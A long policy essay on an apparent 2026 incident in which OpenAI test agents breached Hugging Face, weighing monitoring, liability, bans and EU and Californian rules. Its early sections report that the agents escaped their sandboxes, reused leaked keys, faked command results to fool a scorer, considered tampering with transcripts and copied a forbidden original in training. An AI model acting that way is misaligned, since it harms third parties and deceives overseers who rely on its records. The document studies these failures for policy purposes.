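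On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package server. They then extended their access to other parts of OpenAI's own systems.

### What the agents wrote and what they hid

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly to help the other agents. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

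The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues saw none in the reasoning about transcripts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is consistent with the rest of the evidence, which shows the agents doing damage while pursuing a test score.

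The two reports are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, and whether they do matters to anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their records.

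The outside review gives strong evidence of what happened between 7 and 13 July but weak evidence of why. OpenAI paid no fee, but it set the review period and could redact non-public information. The researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. If it did, their report may make the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were.

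### What a count of test runs can show

OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. Agents in separate training runs had behaved similarly since May, and on 19 July agents running on a third model, which was not used in the Hugging Face attack, also broke out of the bounds set for them.

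Anthropic also found cases when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These figures can't be used to calculate a risk per run, because several runs could have attacked the same organisation. Runs in which the agent had no route to the internet also don't show what it would have done with one. Finally, a search finds only what people thought to look for, and OpenAI got better at finding this behaviour in old transcripts only after the incident had shown it what to search for.

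The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. The estimate is rough because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The phrase "under the same conditions" matters because the failure rate can change greatly with the conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the software and standing instructions that customers get. Suppose, for illustration, that the institute's 8% fell by the same factor. About one run in 1,200 would then go wrong, and a company that started a million runs a day would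 have about 800 failures a day. But the rate could also be higher than 8% if customers' agents had better tools and more time than the ones in the test.

A rate of this kind is good evidence that the behaviour is not a fluke, and it lets a regulator compare two versions of a model on the same test. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. It is even less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because trivial and grave oversteps count equally.

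### The UN panel's three conditions

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, chose the incident as the subject of its first thematic brief. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio's three conditions for loss of control and his view that all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

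According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief treats the first condition, a misaligned goal, as harder to correct than ordinary error. Greater competence reduces a system's mistakes, but it can make a misaligned system worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Thousands of the July agents' actions, over several days, served the same unassigned purpose, which shows that the agents were misaligned and not merely mistaken.

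The agents clearly met the second condition, capability. They found flaws in the package server that its makers did not know about and combined them with weaknesses at Hugging Face. As for the environment, OpenAI had given many separate runs the same password to a shared server, and it let testing continue after the June alert. The brief lists simultaneous failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

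By the panel's definition, the incident is best described as a partial and temporary loss of control. OpenAI failed to direct these agents and, for several weeks, failed to constrain them, but it was able to stop them. The incident supports the claim that AI systems can pursue unintended goals and have the means to act on them. It gives much less support to the claim that the harm could be irreparable, because Hugging Face regained control of its systems within days.

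*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of the brief, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. But the panel refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The agents that were stopped had left their plans in readable notes, so stopping them does not show that anyone could stop more capable agents that hid their plans well. Legislators should not take the lack of an estimate to mean that the risk is small.

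### The case that this was corporate negligence

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel has blamed the wrong party. In their view, the system did what OpenAI built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling this misalignment makes a company's conduct look like a technical mystery. They cite the brief's phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the package server) as an example of language that shifts blame from the company to the model.

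They also object to treating the agents' writing as evidence of what the agents think or want. A language model produces text that is plausible given its training and input, so a message about sacrifice for the group does not prove that any agent had a motive. The panel says that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues find that the brief does not keep to this. A passage quoted in Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, supports their criticism. The passage calls the agents' conduct malicious, on the grounds that their written reasoning identified the actions as unauthorised and the record shows that they carried them out and tried to conceal them. Finally, Tucker and colleagues suspect that stories of startling machine behaviour benefit the companies by advertising how powerful their products are.

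Much of this is right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had mostly excluded research runs. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The UN panel itself calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation" of what happened.

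The best answer is that negligence is only part of the explanation. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. They discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. OpenAI's review of past training runs suggests that agents picked up this habit in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward, so the training strengthened its tendency to do this. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

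"It did exactly what it was built to do" is therefore only partly true, because the system did what its training rewarded but not what its instructions said. A system that pursues rewarded behavior against its instructions is misaligned, whoever is to blame. Careless training can cause misalignment, so a court can hold the developer liable without denying that the system is misaligned.

This answer also doesn't require the agents to have minds. If an agent writes out a plan to fake a result and then fakes it, the text is useful to a monitor whether or not there was any intent behind it. But the answer cannot establish that a carefully run company would have had the same trouble.

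### What each reading implies for the law

If negligence explains the incident, most of the law needed to deal with it already exists. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and could cite the decision of 27 June as evidence that the company did not take reasonable care. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but negligence does not require malice, so this would not be a defence. A statute could add specific security duties, such as isolating test systems, giving each run its own credentials and stopping a run if its agents escape. An inspector could check these measures without reading a model's reasoning or anyone's conversations.

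Liability, however, compensates victims only if they know whom to sue, they can prove what caused the harm, and the defendant can pay. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. The panel's brief raises the problems of proof and payment. These would be minor in a case the size of Hugging Face's, but they would matter a great deal in a disaster, when a court could only divide the company's remaining assets.

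If the agents' goals are the deeper problem, better security deals with only one of the three conditions. Someone would also have to examine how agents behave during training and internal use, and whether bad behavior becomes more common as models improve. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the research model. Supervising training and internal use costs more and reveals more about a company's methods, so it needs stronger justification.

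A legislature can impose security duties and liability before the dispute is settled, because these make sense on either reading. The additional supervision of the systems' behaviour makes sense only if the panel is right that something is wrong with how companies train agents.

### Evidence that would separate the two

The most useful evidence would be a count of how often agents try to escape a secure environment, whether or not they succeed. Suppose OpenAI repaired its sandboxes and gave the same agents the same tasks. If negligence alone caused the incidents, the attempts should largely stop once the rules are clear and properly enforced. If agents kept trying to get out but failed, they would still have the unwanted goal.

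A second experiment would remove the impossible tasks. The misconduct would probably fall sharply, since almost all the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had solved. That result would only partly support the negligence reading, because customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. The agent that first looked for a way out, in May, was working on an ordinary spreadsheet with links it could not open.

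Comparing companies would also help. Anthropic's disclosures show that the problem is not limited to one developer, but its tests were misconfigured, so the disclosures fit either reading. If models made similar attempts at a company with sound security and different training methods, that would suggest a common cause in how developers train agents. The other reading would gain support if the attempts stopped after a developer ceased to reward shortcuts and did not return in tests the model could not recognise as tests.

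The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask, after every serious incident, whether they can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether the developer's remedies would work, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered none of these questions. The company has answered the first itself, using records that no outsider has checked. A legislature that wants an independent answer would therefore have to give investigators a right to see those records.

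## How much intrusion an uncertain risk can justify

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can do unauthorised damage, but nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Legislators still have to decide what the state may demand of companies in the meantime. A meteorite could hit a school, yet no state requires schools to build armoured roofs, because the roofs would be very expensive and save almost nobody. To justify a requirement, a legislator has to show that the harm is possible, how bad it would be, how much of the risk the requirement would remove, and why the people who would bear the burden should accept it.

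Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a rule needs a stronger case if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. A monitoring statute goes through that process, and a company whose own agents escape its control is hardly a bystander, though a company arguably is one when a criminal misuses its chatbot. But the statute applies before any harm occurs, so it needs more support than a law that punishes harm already done.

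### The proportionality test on a real duty

European and British courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a measure that limits someone's rights goes too far. In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the judges applied it to a businessman whose assets Britain had frozen after Russia invaded Ukraine. They asked four questions:

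1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) explains that an alternative counts under the third question only if it would not compromise the aim. American courts use different tests, but many of the questions overlap.

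For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), an event is catastrophic under the law if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Preventing such events is plainly important enough, and a court could accept this without knowing how likely they are.

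The reporting duty is rationally connected to its aim, but only loosely. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved on 8 May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, so a report on April to June could easily have arrived after the attack. The summaries are also only as reliable as the company's own assessments. Quarterly reports are better at revealing slow trends, such as a rise over a year from one escape attempt in 10,000 runs to one in 1,000. That is probably enough for a court, which asks only whether the measure can contribute to its aim. The duty is also well targeted. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that the hard question in AI policy is where the risk arises and whether a rule applies there. The July agents were in internal use, which these reports cover.

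Voluntary reports would be less intrusive. Supporters of SB 53 told the legislature that it required little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. This suggests that the burden is light, but it also raises the question of why the law is needed. The best answer is that a company can abandon a voluntary practice in a quarter when the report would embarrass it. Annual reports would be cheaper, but a company could train, use and replace a model between two of them. The state would also have a stronger case in court because legislators had considered harsher rules. A 2024 bill that the governor vetoed would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records.

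The duty comfortably passes the balancing test. The summaries go to the state in confidence and are exempt from the public records law, and developers don't have to hand over customers' conversations. Officials estimated that enforcement would cost the state about $2 million a year for eight staff, although they assumed that the Department of Justice would receive the reports. If each report took $250,000 of a developer's staff time, four a year would cost $1 million, or 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

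A duty to hand over every customer conversation each quarter would have the same aim, and officials might well find something useful. It would probably still fail, because a summary or a small sample would serve almost as well and the intrusion into private life would be enormous.

The test has a weakness in security cases, where courts give ministers wide latitude because ministers answer to the public and have experts and secret information that judges lack. In Shvidler's case, the majority gave ministers that latitude and upheld the freeze on his assets, although nobody had accused him of a crime. A government would surely claim the same latitude for AI, but its claim would be weaker where the companies know more than officials.

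Courts sometimes reject a government's case for a restriction. In 2013 the British government lost a case over sanctions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because ministers could not explain why general rules were sufficient for other banks but not for this one. A law that singled out one AI developer for a risk they all share would have the same defect. Courts also judge a measure by the circumstances at the time of the hearing, so a monitoring law that is proportionate in 2026 could become disproportionate if the evidence of danger weakened.

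### A break-even sum

Under the principle of proportionality, a legislator must weigh the risk, but the principle includes no method for doing so. In cost-benefit analysis, the legislator puts a monetary value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and chooses the policy with the best total. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, but a legislator can instead calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the policy's expected benefits to cover its costs.

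Suppose a monitoring regime costs $2 billion a year and removes 10% of the chance of a $10 trillion loss. If the loss were certain to happen this year, the regime would be worth $1 trillion. It costs 0.2% of that, so it breaks even if the yearly probability of the loss is 0.2%. In general, the break-even probability is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk removed. These inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

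| Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| $200 million | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.02% |
| $2 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 2% |
| $2 billion | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.04% |
| $2 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $2 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.02% |
| $4 billion | 5% | $5 trillion | 1.6% |

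In the last row, each input is only a factor of two worse, but the break-even probability is eight times higher. A yearly chance of 0.2% comes to about 2% over ten years.

The estimate of how much risk monitoring removes deserves the most suspicion, because nobody has measured it for any monitoring regime. A sponsor who claims 10% should be able to explain which failures the monitors would catch and how people would respond. If the regime made a catastrophe more likely, for instance because a company's own security staff became less careful when they thought someone else was watching, it would be unjustified however probable the catastrophe was. The calculation also leaves out the smaller incidents that monitors might prevent and the useful products they might delay.

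### Precaution, and the value of waiting

The precautionary principle is the view that a society may guard against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a mild version for the environment. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone must still decide which measures are cost-effective. A stronger version forbids an activity until its sponsor proves it safe. This would amount to a ban on frontier models, since no developer can fully prove that its model is safe.

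The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. Similarly, if a regulator delays a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers may find the flaws in hospital software first. Sunstein does accept special precautions against catastrophe, provided that someone assesses their costs and the new dangers they create. His objection is weaker against monitoring than against delay, because a monitored product can stay on sale. Monitoring still has risks, such as the theft of confidential security reports held by a government office.

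A legislator can also accept some burdens now to keep options open. This makes sense when the harm would be irreversible and better evidence is expected. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to act on AI before they know which action they will need. It assumes that AI could, within ten years, transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, that its capabilities, risks and benefits are profoundly uncertain, and that governments will inevitably have some oversight of it.

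Some invented numbers show when this is better than acting at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is dangerous, in which case it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Otherwise it is harmless, and the facts will be clear in three years. If AI is dangerous, the full regime costs $2 billion a year and prevents an expected $10 billion of losses, a net gain of $8 billion a year. Until the facts are clear, the expected benefit is only a tenth of that $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, so running the regime now loses money. But suppose the regime takes two years to build from nothing, and a small office could have the staff and methods ready for $100 million a year, or $300 million over the three years. If AI proves dangerous, the office avoids a two-year delay that would lose $16 billion in net benefits. A one-in-ten chance of avoiding that loss is worth $1.6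 billion, so the office is a better use of money than running the full regime now.

The example depends on clear evidence arriving before the disaster. If the disaster itself would be the first clear sign, waiting has no benefit. The example also depends on the office staying small. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that bombings after the invention of dynamite helped the FBI's surveillance operations grow. A legislature that wants to be able to reverse its decision later should therefore also make the new powers expire unless it renews them.

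### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject any policy that depends on a probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they find no sound way to estimate that probability. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing on record. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but no comparable model exists for technology and politics. That leaves only personal judgments, which differ greatly.

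Their main evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 that paid participants to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The median among people with strong records in forecasting other events was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero.

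Track records cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1% and so badly exaggerates rare dangers. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

In a cost-benefit calculation, the tournament's forecasts matter less than the dollar value placed on extinction. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 12% is about 0.16% a year, 3% is about 0.04%, and 0.38% is about 0.005%. All three are below the 0.2% at which the sample regime breaks even, but that threshold assumes a loss of $10 trillion, and extinction would cost far more. If the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of the world's economic output, the break-even probability falls to 0.002%, below all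 three forecasts. People who put no limit on the value will find every precaution worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an official cannot justify a restriction based on a probability without explaining where it came from.

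Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied on the newsletter (formerly AI Snake Oil) that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. He agrees that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also be helpful if it is high. This is a good reply, because low estimates are no better grounded than high ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend drawn from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe only current technology.

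*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates as a way to see who predicts AI progress accurately. This defense answers less of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection than break-even analysis does, because they already accept forecasts of progress, which can prove right or wrong within a few years. A legislator who uses break-even analysis has to claim only that the risk is above some threshold, not that it is 3% or 0.38%, and can show voters the calculation. The method fails when reasonable people disagree about whether the risk is above the threshold. A cheaper measure with a lower threshold is then easier to defend.

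### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to withstand harm and recover from it, than restrict the technology. This would mean paying people who report software flaws, helping schools and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They argue that attempts to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands are brittle, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. They cite the early internet, when teenagers could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Better software and faster repairs provided a lasting remedy without restricting access to computers.

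The dispute with supporters of monitoring is narrower than it looks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they expect to help however AI turns out. These include transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, reports of adverse events, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. California's quarterly summaries would belong on the list. A legislature can impose such duties without deciding who is right about extinction. *AI as Normal Technology* disagrees with much of the safety movement about requiring licences to build models and banning their open release, because these measures could concentrate power in a few companies.

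The weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is the assumption that companies will remove misbehaving systems early. Their essay says that a robot that stole paperclips to save time would be shut down and redesigned immediately. But OpenAI kept testing for weeks after the first signs of trouble, and even if that was negligence, a policy has to work for negligent companies too. Resilience also depends on enough of society surviving the shock to recover. Some critics accept the policies anyway. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the comparison with earlier inventions but says that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not fall behind attackers.

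### Why liability is not enough

Liability law would intrude less than monitoring. The state would not tell companies how to build or test a model, but would make them pay for the harm they caused. A company that expected to pay the full cost would take every precaution worth taking, and it knows its own systems better than any inspector does. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that liability is better than trying to assess the risks in advance, but warns that, besides the problem of proof, fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

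The prospect of paying damages is too weak a deterrent for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might be able to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion a year. But the company could pay at most $500 billion after the disaster, so the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $500 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so shareholders are better off without it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It arises whenever the damage exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, which can happen well short of extinction.

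Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, and insurers would have a reason to inspect what they cover. The United States has required nuclear operators to have financial cover since 1957, but the same law caps what the industry must pay, and no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large to compensate. Hugging Face, for example, might receive more than its own losses if OpenAI's conduct had also risked something far worse. This would restore the incentive to take care before a disaster happens, but the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do that.

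Liability therefore works best alongside monitoring. It gives companies a reason to avoid harms they can pay for, and victims can use the records that monitors require to find out whom to sue.

### Monitoring or a ban

The uncontrollability argument may be too strong to justify monitoring. If a system could not be controlled, people would only learn from monitoring it that they had lost control. Anyone who expects this of a future system has good reason to ask that nobody build it, rather than to ask for inspectors.

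Many people do ask for that. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed it. The statement is more moderate than a call to stop AI, since the prohibition would not cover today's products and could end once both conditions were met.

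A ban would have to meet the same tests as a reporting duty. Suppose it cost $500 billion a year in lost benefits and removed 90% of the chance of a $10 trillion loss. It would break even if the yearly probability of that loss were about 5.6%, 28 times the figure for monitoring. For a $1,000 trillion loss, the break-even probability would be 0.056%, so people who fear extinction can reasonably favour a ban that seems excessive to people who expect costly accidents. Under the proportionality test, the ban's defenders would also have to show that no milder measure could prevent the harm. They would also need to define which systems count as superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor press supporters of strong restrictions to specify their limits, for example whether they would control the movement of researchers between countries. A government enforcing a worldwide ban might well end up imposing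 such controls.

The case for monitoring assumes that people can control AI systems now but may not be able to later, which is a weaker premise than the case for a ban requires. Monitoring then serves as an early warning. The premise is consistent with what happened in 2026, when OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it tried. The argument fails if control is already impossible or will be lost without any sign.

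The warning helps only if a dangerous tendency becomes visible while people can still act on it, and if someone then acts, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 on an urgent loss of control at an AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. It also proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental failure of the means of control.

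A legislature that chooses monitoring over a ban should therefore state in advance what evidence would make it reconsider. If evaluators found that a model had concealed its behaviour from its developer for months, or if a serious escape occurred without any of the smaller oversteps that preceded the July attack, the premise that monitoring gives early warning would be in doubt and the case for prohibition would be much stronger.

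## Choosing whether to watch risky uses or powerful models

A monitoring law has to define which systems it covers. Legislators can define them by use, so that the duties apply to any AI that helps choose employees or grant loans, however simple the program. They can also define them by model, so that the duties fall on developers of the most powerful systems, regardless of how customers use them. The EU's AI Act does both, in separate chapters, while California and New York define them by model.

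### The EU's list of risky uses

The AI Act sorts uses into tiers. The top tier bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. From 2 December 2026 the bans also cover systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The next tier is high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, for example in hiring, education, credit, policing or critical infrastructure, and others because they keep a regulated product safe, such as a lift or a medical device. Further down, chatbot providers must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and the Act places almost no requirements on most other software.

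A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants must design it to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what went wrong. An employer that uses the program must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A recruiter with the right training must be able to override the ranking. The seller must also collect and analyse data on how well the program works for as long as customers use it.

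None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to comply at high cost without knowing exactly how.

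The delay will have effects after 2027 because the duties will not apply to designs already on sale when they take effect. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes. The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard plan for monitoring after release. The Commission must instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies gain flexibility, but a regulator will find it harder to compare two hiring programs if their makers measured different things.

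### Whether human overseers catch errors

Much of the protection in the high-risk tier depends on the person who oversees the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that an official be able to override the machine, and some required the official's involvement to be meaningful. All were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence Green gathered suggests that they cannot. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency adopts a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and the agency and the seller can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

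Newer experiments mostly support him, though they show people failing in different ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, because radiologists would have more reason to trust the machine.

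People can reject much of a machine's advice and still fail to remove its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some were advised by an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others by one that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They often rejected the advice, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Even so, those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men, whereas professionals working alone somewhat favoured women.

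This result casts doubt on one of the Act's remedies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it no less than the fair AI. Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

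With AI agents, fatigue adds to the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A test described by the software blog Hyrax gives better evidence. Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so an outsider should repeat the test before legislators rely on it.

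Human oversight sometimes works. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who want the EU to require tests of human oversight cite drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time and child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. The driver can see the road and the welfare worker may know the family, so each has information that the machine lacks. But a programmer who has been approving an AI agent's commands all afternoon often has less information about the next one than the agent has.

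A law could therefore require evidence that the overseers of a particular system catch its errors. A regulator could have the employer slip known mistakes into the recruiter's normal work and count how many she corrects. If she corrects 14 out of 100, the employer has met the duty only on paper. Green would go further and require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show evidence for its human oversight plan and then submit the plan for public approval.

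### What a law about uses leaves out

A list of risky uses covers only those its drafters thought of. Annex III does not list cybersecurity tests, for example, so it would not have covered the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The list also suits a program with one purpose better than an agent that might sort invoices and then write software. The seller is also the first to decide whether its product belongs on the list. It can conclude that a product with a listed use poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the product.

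But a law on powerful models would miss much of what the list covers. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program that counted nationality as a factor to choose which families to investigate over childcare benefits, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The discriminatory AI in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues was a simple statistical model, trained on data from 528 people, of a kind that an ordinary laptop could train. Programs like these will never come near a threshold for frontier models, but people can still lose jobs or homes because of them.

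### Counting the operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

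California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds a revenue threshold. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every developer above the computing threshold must publish reports on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state the regular summaries on internal use. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

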